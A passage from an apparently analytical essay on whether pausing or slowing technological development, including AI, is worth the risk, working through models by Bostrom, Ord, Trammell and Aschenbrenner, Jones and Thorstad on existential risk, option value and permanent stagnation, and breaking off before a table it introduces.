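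In his 2013 paper, Bostrom also argues that setting a civilisation up well is much more important than starting it early. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that starts from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. It might also do best to save its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would take less energy.

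### Whether progress brings the end forward

The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* keeps the end of the good period fixed. Ord asks what happens if faster progress moves the end too. He plots the value humanity produces per year against time and measures the value of a future by the area under the curve. He then imagines that all progress, moral and political as well as technical, arrives δt years early, which shifts the whole curve left.

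Write v₀ for the value of a year at present and v₁ for the value of a year at the very end. People skip δt years at the present level. If humanity's end falls on a fixed date, they also get δt extra years at the final level, and the future changes in value by about

(v₁ − v₀) δt

If the end comes forward along with everything else, they lose the years they skipped and get nothing in return:

−v₀ δt

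Suppose a year at the end would be worth a thousand times as much as a year now. If the date of the end is fixed, bringing progress forward by a year gains 999 present years' worth of value. If the end also comes a year earlier, bringing progress forward loses one present year's worth. A year's delay has the opposite effect, so it would be a large loss in the first case and a small gain in the second.

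Ord sorts possible endings for humanity by this test in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought. The dates when the sun will burn out and an asteroid will hit don't depend on how fast people invent things. But if humanity eventually destroys itself with a weapon, uses up some vital resource or is brought down by accumulated bureaucracy, faster progress may bring that end sooner. Ord finds both kinds of ending very plausible and doesn't say which is more likely. He says he isn't arguing against progress, but he objects that historians and economists have shown how much it improved people's lives without asking how humanity will end, a question their evidence can't answer.

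The difference between the formulas gives some support to the case for progress. If p is the chance that the end is fixed, advancing progress has a positive expected value whenever p is greater than v₀/v₁. So if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, any chance of a fixed end above 10% is enough. Ord regards this as a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, also recommends acting as if the end is fixed, but for a different reason. It argues that a civilisation that destroyed itself probably hadn't spread far, governed itself well or lasted long, so futures with a fixed end should contain more value in total. But it accepts that people ought to slow technological progress if a moving end were fifteen times as probable as a fixed one and futures with a fixed end were only ten times as valuable.

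But on Ord's formulas, the gain from hurrying depends on how good the final years are, not on the total value of the future. A future that is ten times as valuable because it lasts ten times as long gives nobody more reason to hurry, since duration appears in neither formula. If the final years are a hundred times as good as the present, then even at odds of fifteen to one on a moving end, a year's advance gains (99 − 15)/16, or about five present years' worth of value. The reply's stronger point is that faster progress might itself make a self-inflicted end more likely, which Ord's simplest model ignores.

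Bostrom's own example avoids the problem of the moving end. Ord points out that Bostrom had in mind a head start that lasts while humanity is spreading through space and then fades, without changing when the stars burn out. Such a head start replaces years at the present level with years at the peak, so it is good whenever the peak is better than the present.

The formulas leave out duration, and this matters more for the symmetry claim than the sign does. A year's advance is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value. The value of preventing extinction, however, grows in proportion to the length of the future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the present dangers, raising that to 81% adds 1.25% to the expected value of everything to come. Ord estimates that a one-year advance is worth about as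 much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival for a species that would otherwise last a million years at a steady high level. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

The loss from a delayed technology is proportional to the delay, but under permanent stagnation the technology never arrives, so some value can be lost in every remaining year and the total loss grows with the length of the whole future. Ord accepts this when he says that his doubts about advancing progress do not undermine the argument that progress is better than stasis and needs protection if it is fragile.

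History offers some evidence about how often a missed technology is missed for good. Ord notes that people invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so a society that failed to invent it would have got it later from its neighbours. Historians disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened eventually if it hadn't begun where it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once. These cases suggest that the great majority of useful inventions are hard to miss permanently, but they aren't a fair sample, because inventions that nobody ever made leave no trace and can't be counted.

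### What people gain by waiting

The natural objection to the symmetry claim is that people who miss out on a technology can still develop it later, while extinction rules out every later benefit, including the missed technology itself. If people develop a dangerous technology too soon, they may not get a second attempt.

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly with forests and rivers in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the standard account. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a problem with two periods. The owner of a piece of land must decide whether to develop it now or leave it as it is. Development is irreversible, but an owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it in the second period. By then, the owner will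 know how much the land is worth in either condition. If P is the second-period value of the land left alone, and B its second-period value once built on, the value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(P, B)] − max(E[P], E[B])

Here E stands for expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning the facts and then picking the better use. The second is what the owner can expect by picking the use that looks better on average before learning the facts. The first term is never smaller than the second, so the option value is never negative, even if the owner is not risk-averse.

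The same reasoning can apply to a dangerous technology. Suppose, as an illustration, that a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the future is worth 100. Otherwise it kills everybody and the future is worth nothing. A future without the technology is worth 10. Developing it now has an expected value of 80. If a pause would lower the value of the good future from 100 to 99, but would also reveal whether the technology was safe, people could use it only if it was. The expected value of pausing is then

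0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 10 = 81.2

If the pause reveals nothing, people face the same gamble afterwards, now worth only 79.2. The knowledge is worth 2 and waiting loses 0.8, so whether to pause depends entirely on whether anybody learns anything. Fisher makes the same point about investment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter for governments doing cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance.

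This condition is harder to satisfy for a new technology than for a forest. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's result concerns information that arrives over time whether or not anybody develops the land. Botanists can keep studying a forest while it stands, but engineers discover many of a machine's faults by building it. A ban that covers small versions may therefore also stop the research that was the reason for waiting.

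Keeping an option open is also a matter of degree. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that actions can be more or less reversible, and that delay often reduces the benefits or lets a rare opportunity pass. It says delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

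There is little evidence about how large option values are, and the OECD chapter describes mixed results. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that for tropical forests in Costa Rica, the option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people near Clear Lake in Iowa what they would pay for cleaner water now, and what it would take for them to give up the chance to wait a year and learn more. The chance to learn was worth more than 75% of their total willingness to pay, though only 158 people took part. We can infer little from either result about a choice that puts the whole future at stake, and one probably has to estimate the value of waiting separately for each technology.

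Option value doesn't refute the symmetry claim about size, because permanent stagnation is by definition irreversible. But it does affect how to judge a particular refusal: a parliament that rejects a research programme this year is responsible only for how much it raised the chance of permanent stagnation.

Arrow and Fisher's owner faces only one irreversible choice. The OECD chapter contrasts this with climate policy, where a government may either spend money it cannot recover by acting or allow irreversible warming by waiting. If not developing a technology can also become irreversible, a pause no longer keeps every option open.

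### How a pause could become permanent

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another forum post, describes three ways a halt to AI development could last. Governments might ban the work outright, as many have done with human cloning. They might begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany stopped some of its nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months, but the moratorium became part of a plan to close them all. Governments might also set rules so strict that they amount to a ban. The post compares this with the treatment of nuclear energy in the United States.

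These examples make it believable that a pause would outlive its original purpose, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be permanent. Germany gave up nuclear power, but France and China did not, and a later German government could reverse the decision. All three examples cover only decades, and on Bostrom's arithmetic a delay of a few decades hardly matters. A ban would forfeit the long-term future only if it covered every country able to develop the technology and lasted for as long as humanity survives.

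Bostrom doubts that a plateau could easily last that long. He sees the present human condition as a narrow band between the technology people need merely to survive and technological maturity. Humanity is less likely to stay within that band over longer periods. For example, a worldwide ban with a 10% chance of collapsing each century would have a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years but only about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand.

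The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the chance of collapse stays at 10% per century. Suppose instead that it starts at 10% but halves every century, because the regime that enforces the ban keeps getting better at it. The ban then has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. A plateau therefore becomes improbable over long periods only if the chance of breaking it doesn't fall too quickly. Bostrom suggests how this chance might fall when he describes a stable world government that could use constant surveillance, and drugs or other means of controlling people's brains, to make its own overthrow impossible. He also warns that any system able to watch the whole world's population indefinitely, even one set up to prevent a catastrophe, would carry a serious risk of permanent stagnation.

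Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, might keep institutions stable for extremely long periods. It regards such institutions as a possible existential risk if their values are badly chosen and too inflexible, though some stability may also be necessary to preserve liberal democracy. If AGI can stabilise institutions in this way, an eternal ban on advanced AI is less plausible than an eternal ban on another technology. A regime that enforced the ban strictly would give up what may be the best tool for staying in power, while one that kept advanced AI for itself wouldn't really have stopped the technology.

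A version of this problem arises for very long pauses. Some longtermists have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself reasonably safe and then postpones irreversible projects, such as settling space, until it has worked out what is valuable. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for how long this should take that range from centuries to a million years. Even a million years would be only a thousandth of a billion-year future. Hanson objects that people living through such a period would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and that if ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent it from ever ending.

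*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a related complaint that the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal when implemented. Markets and elections constantly produce changes that nobody approved in advance. Preventing irreversible change for thousands of years would require somebody with the power to restrain them. A twenty-year moratorium on one technology requires far less power, which is a reason not to assume that every pause is equally likely to become permanent.

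A plateau can be harmful even if it is bound to end. Bostrom says that it could end in a breakthrough to maturity or in a collapse, and perhaps extinction. He compares humanity with a rocket in mid-air. If the pilot throttles back until the rocket hovers, it will crash when the fuel runs out. If it burns fuel faster, it may escape the Earth's gravity. The comparison shows why even a temporary pause can be fatal, since people who stop may run out of time to start again. It doesn't show that humanity should go as fast as it can, and Bostrom stresses that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one.

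### A break-even calculation

We can now weigh the benefit of a pause against the chance that it never ends. Suppose, for illustration, that developing some technology now carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that pausing first would lower the risk to 15%, and that the pause has a chance q of becoming permanent. To favour the symmetry claim as much as possible, assume that permanent stagnation is worthless, exactly like extinction. Assume also that delay is harmless, which is nearly true on Bostrom's view of the future, although delay can be very bad for people alive now who would die waiting.

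Without the pause, humanity has an 80% chance of a good future. With it, the chance is 0.85(1 − q), since the pause must end and the technology must then go well. The pause pays if

0.85(1 − q) > 0.80

that is, if q is below 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%.

A pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% is a mistake if it has even a one-in-ten chance of lasting forever, because a permanent pause gives up the whole 85% chance of success and the reduction in risk is only five percentage points. In general, a pause is a mistake if its chance of becoming permanent is greater than (r − s)/(1 − s), where r is the risk without the pause and s is the risk with it.

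| Risk without the pause | Risk with the pause | The pause pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |

If nobody learns anything during the pause and the technology remains just as dangerous, the limit is zero. As the last row shows, a given reduction in danger justifies a slightly larger gamble when the technology is more dangerous to begin with, because there is less to lose.

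The limit on q rises if life on a plateau has some value. Suppose a permanent plateau is worth a fraction w of the good future, and people who never develop the technology never run its risk. The pause is then worthwhile if q is below 0.05/(0.85 − w). For w = 0.5, the limit is 14%. For w = 0.76, roughly the value of a billion-year plateau under the ceiling on value, it is 56%. If w is above 0.8, the pause is worthwhile even if it is certain to be permanent, because a guaranteed plateau is then better than an 80% chance of the good future and a 20% chance of nothing. Someone who accepts the symmetry claim about size should therefore be much more afraid of a permanent pause than someone who rejects it, even if they agree about every probability.

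By contrast, counting the value lost to delay lowers the limit. If the wait uses up 1% of the value of the good future, and the plateau is again worthless, the limit falls from 5.9% to 4.9%. If it uses up 5%, the limit is 0.9%. A fifty-year pause would use up 5% if humanity had only a thousand good years ahead, but with a billion years ahead, the loss would be negligible.

Stagnation is also possible without a pause. An accident with a new technology might frighten governments into banning it for good. If going ahead at once carries a 5% chance of permanent stagnation, in addition to the 20% risk of catastrophe, pausing is better as long as the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below 10.6%. Someone who argues against a moratorium because it may never end should say how much the moratorium would raise the chance of a permanent ban.

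The hardest number to estimate is q. A ban forfeits the good future if it lasts for a billion years, which most people would presumably consider far less than 5.9% likely, or if something else, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. Suppose that the danger from everything else is constant while the ban lasts, that the ban is equally likely to end in any year, and that the technology would remove these other dangers if it went well. Then q is below 5.9% only if, in any given year, the ban is more than sixteen times as likely to end as humanity is. The longer the ban is expected to last, the lower the yearly danger from everything else must be to keep q below 5.9%.

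| Danger from everything else, per century | Longest average pause that still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 6,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 600 years |
| 1 in 6 | About 34 years |

The first row roughly describes a civilisation that faces only natural disasters. It could wait several thousand years. For a civilisation that faces a one-in-six risk each century, a pause averaging fifty years would be too long, even if it was meant to be temporary.

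## Does holding technology back make extinction less likely?

A society that stops developing new technology still has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and the longer it stays at that stage, the more likely one of them is to destroy it. But new technology can also lead to extinction, so whether holding it back makes people safer depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technology and how much from new.

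### The danger of waiting and the danger of moving

The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For instance, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. In the simplest case, this risk is the same whether people take the step this year or in fifty years.

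Suppose existing dangers carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year. A new technology would remove all of these dangers, but introducing it carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction.

| What people do | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving the introduction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce it now | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Wait 20 years and halve the transition risk | 96.1% | 95% | 91.3% |
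| Wait 50 years and halve the transition risk | 90.5% | 95% | 86% |
| Wait 50 years and remove the transition risk | 90.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Never introduce it, over 1,000 years | 13.5% | – | 13.5% |

Twenty years of successful safety research is worth the wait. Fifty years hardly would be, even if the research made the introduction perfectly safe.

This conclusion holds only if the state risk is far higher than the risk from natural causes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in a given year is below one in 870,000. At that rate, a thousand years of waiting would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, so the case against waiting depends almost entirely on human-made dangers.

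To work out when waiting stops being worthwhile, let h be the yearly hazard from existing dangers, and r(t) the transition risk after t years of preparation. If people introduce the technology in year t, they come through with probability

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

This goes on rising while

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) > h

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe introduction grows. Once that rate falls to the background hazard, further delay does more harm than good. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) traces this condition to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom's (2026) timing model.

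If safety research cuts the transition risk by a steady proportion k each year, people should stop waiting when the risk reaches h/(h + k). In the example, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about sixteen years, until the transition risk falls to 2%. Their overall chance of survival is then about 95%. If research removes only 1% a year, the threshold is 17%, so they should accept the initial 10% risk at once. A government that fears for its own country may use a higher h than is right for humanity as a whole. If it puts the chance of its own destruction in a war at 1% a year, it would accept a transition risk of 9% even with the faster research.

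In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies similar reasoning to superintelligent AI. Delay gives researchers more time to work out how to make such a system safe, but it also prolongs exposure to dangers the system might remove, such as those from synthetic biology. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

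These calculations assume that the new technology is dangerous only when people introduce it. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use is also a source of state risk, and training a stronger one adds a step risk. If a laboratory spreads the same gains in capability over more months, people are exposed to the existing systems for longer, while the step risk stays the same. So a slowdown reduces the danger only if researchers use the time to make later systems safer.

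How much time that takes depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous per month as regulators allow, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in all. To stay ahead of rivals, it has to finish everything, including development, within 30 months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the regulators' limit and the 30-month limit. In the scenario, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI is 75% if development goes at full speed. The laboratory could instead do safety research first and then go through the same development, with spare computing power still going to safety. That would lower the chance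 to 8%, even at the lowest productivity for which Gan can show that this plan meets both limits. The gap between 75% and 8% shows how much could depend on safety research, but it is poor evidence of the actual effect because the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Why growth might be safer

Two models try to explain why existential risk might rise and then fall as people get richer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft he reissued in 2020, divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes safety goods, from pollution controls to laboratory protection. The hazard at any moment is

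δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the risk. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the risk of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist, not on how many there are per person.

Suppose first that society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, so that both sectors grow at the same rate. The hazard then falls towards zero if β is greater than ε, but grows with the economy if ε is greater. With ε at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of both sectors raises the hazard by about 15%, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

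But people would have reason to change those shares as they get richer, because more consumption adds less and less to their wellbeing, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes relatively more valuable. Even selfish and impatient people therefore move resources into safety. If ε is only moderately greater than β, the hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth would then make the next few decades more dangerous but improve the chance of long-run survival. If ε exceeds β by too much and research yields diminish too quickly, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

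Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with something simpler. They let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the hazard curve over time, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). They then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. If humanity crosses a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, it faces half as much risk there, although the hazard next year may be higher as a result. If progress stops, the hazard stays above zero forever, so X is infinite and survival is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions they would presumably not survive one.

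This argument works only if dangerous and protective developments speed up together. In one of the paper's counterexamples, technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective measures multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that depends only on time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, and protective measures improve no faster than before, cumulative risk is infinite.

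Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is now

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows. They assume that β is greater than α, which means that people could lower the hazard by keeping consumption where it is and spending all further growth on safety. At first the planner allows everything, and the hazard rises. Later, restrictions tighten faster than technology adds danger. Long-run survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly the marginal value of consumption falls, is greater than 1.

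In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rising for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Per year of progress, this is about 700 times Ord's estimate of the value of an early start, which was equivalent to a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. If these figures are anywhere near right, the effect of progress on survival matters far more than the benefit of having good things sooner.

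With the same parameters, catastrophe would still be certain if technology improved for ever but grew only as the fifth power of time, because the hazard would fall too slowly.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But minimising the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens is not quite the same as maximising value. A stagnant society with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year is certain to perish eventually, but it lasts 100,000 years on average. Someone who thinks that value has a low ceiling might prefer that to a 65% chance of a much longer future.

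Policy is the weakest part of these models. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument that the present danger will pass. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands his criticism. The newer model still depends on somebody weighing consumption against safety on behalf of everyone.

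A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI system whose values were locked in before anyone understood how growth creates danger might keep underestimating that danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They also say that their paper does not argue against regulating dangerous technology, since growth makes people safer partly by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

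### How much risk is growth worth?

The parameter γ also affects how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue with AI that raises its consumption but might kill everybody. According to a Markus Academy (2023) summary of his talk on the model, a planner with logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing) would use AI for 40 years, increasing consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

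We can reproduce these numbers by supposing that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction a year, and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 10% / 1% = 10

People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, this ratio starts at 6 and rises by only 0.1 a year, so they stop after 40 years. When γ is higher, the ratio reaches ten much sooner.

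| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In later slides, Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at 33% for logarithmic utility and at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. He says that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have more than they need a fourth television. With γ at 2 and the assumptions behind the table, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death.

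Longer lives have a much stronger effect. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Jones found that if AI cut mortality in half, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Somebody with a 1% chance of dying each year can expect another hundred years of life, and halving that chance makes it two hundred. If they discount the future by 1% a year, the two prospects are worth 50 and about 67 present years, so they should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death to halve their annual risk. Jones writes in the slides that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

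This reasoning assumes that extinction is bad only because the people now alive would die. If a vast future also matters, a 25% chance of losing it is far too great a risk to take for longer lives, unless the same technology also makes that future much more likely.

A planner who can only use AI or refrain from it also lacks the option of paying to make it safer, which Jones considers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. Given the values that American policymakers place on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

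### If discovery itself is the danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from common materials. On this view, it was lucky that physics made nuclear weapons hard to build.

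Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, there is no effective global authority, and some actors would use a destructive technology. By devastation, Bostrom means a catastrophe that kills at least 15% of the world's population, or something comparably severe. That threshold is well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology would kill everyone.

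The urn model seems to support stopping technological development. If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand draws and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. Drawing more slowly only postpones the risk. The arguments for moving quickly through dangerous periods fail in this model, because humanity faces each danger once at any speed.

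Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this possibility by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well as its level:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ measures how the danger changes when people make several discoveries at once. With x fixed, if ζ is 1, simultaneous discoveries are exactly as dangerous in total as discoveries made in sequence, so speed makes no difference to cumulative risk, as in the urn. Faster progress is more dangerous if ζ is greater than 1, perhaps because inventions interact before anybody has understood them, and safer if ζ is less than 1. When transition risk is the only risk, a complete and permanent stop is safest whatever the value of ζ, because people never reach the later dangers.

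This changes if a planner spends on safety, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs about the same whether two laboratories or twenty are doing risky work. Faster progress can then lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings.

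The urn also leaves out the dangers that people have already drawn. The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article from a business publication, argues that if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiment, faster growth increases transition risk, and there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is still above zero. The case for a permanent stop therefore holds only if the world is already almost perfectly safe, or if people dismantle the dangerous things in it before stopping.

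Another reply is that people have some control over which balls they draw first. If vaccines and disease surveillance arrive before cheap tools for making pathogens, a technology that would have been fatal may do little harm. Bostrom calls this strategy of seeking protective technologies first "differential technological development". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could come soon, even a few years of this approach might be quite valuable. It also treats the economic models as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

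Bostrom does not recommend a general halt to technological development, which he thinks is hardly realistic and would be harmful enough to be an existential catastrophe in its own right. He looks instead to stronger preventive policing and global governance, although institutions with such powers could cause the permanent stagnation he fears. The vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to restrict particular discoveries and to change the conditions under which people make them. It supports permanent stagnation only if those measures fail and technologies that destroy civilisation by default are common enough to pose a greater danger than everything new technology could protect against.

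### How much is one rescue worth?

If new dangers keep coming, surviving one of them is less valuable than it first appears. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

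V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which makes v/r. The gain is therefore

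fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, and removing it entirely is worth one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes a rescue more likely to be needed, but also shortens the future humanity can expect afterwards.

If the risk stays high, assuming that later centuries are worth more adds only a little to the value of reducing it. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk this century is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century would be worth only 45 present centuries if every century had the same value. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is very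 high cannot use that belief to show that reducing it has astronomical value, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

This is why the time of perils matters so much. Let the risk stay at 20% for N centuries and then drop to a permanently lower level. Thorstad's formula gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
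|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Saving humanity from extinction is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad thinks this combination is unlikely. The Kuznets curve is one reason to expect it, but in that model people become safe by growing rich enough to pay for safety, which they cannot do if growth stalls.

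This gives the symmetry claim some support. Suppose that a stagnant civilisation would always face a 20% risk of extinction per century, and that mature technology would reduce the risk to 0.01%. The future is then worth 4 centuries without the technology and 9,999 with it, so never developing it would lose more than 99.9% as much value as extinction would. This result doesn't assume that people settle space or that their quality of life improves. But if a stagnant civilisation could keep its risk to 0.1% per century, stagnation would lose only 90% as much, and if it could reduce the risk to 0.01% without new technology, stagnation would lose nothing through higher risk.

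If no technology will ever lower the risk of extinction, far less value is at stake in extinction, and ordinary benefits look better by comparison. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, doubling the value of every century would add four centuries' worth of value, while removing all of this century's extinction risk would add one.

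## What changes if only people alive today count?

Most of the value discussed so far belongs to people who do not exist yet. If only people alive today count, much less is at stake. But a delay of twenty or thirty years, which hardly matters to the very long future, can determine whether some of them benefit at all.

In 2003, Bostrom compared extinction with world poverty and disease on this view, at first assuming that nobody alive had a real chance of seeing humanity settle space. He then argued that people shouldn't dismiss that chance. Some technologists expected a cure for ageing within decades, and because technological forecasts are unreliable, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%. Even a 1% chance could be worth a great deal if the benefit were large enough.

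How much people alive today would gain depends on what a person could do with vast resources. Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and it is far from clear that people would soon stop benefiting from more of either. If so, people alive today need humanity to survive and need to live long enough to benefit. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with faster technological development, but someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the two.

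### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026) quantifies this tradeoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence would not keep people safe either. He thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching with a risk x of failure raises life expectancy if

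(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, if x is below about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀)

At a constant death rate m, people live for 1/m years on average, so the fraction on the right is the value of the life people have now divided by the value of the life they could have. The table shows the highest risk that passes this test.

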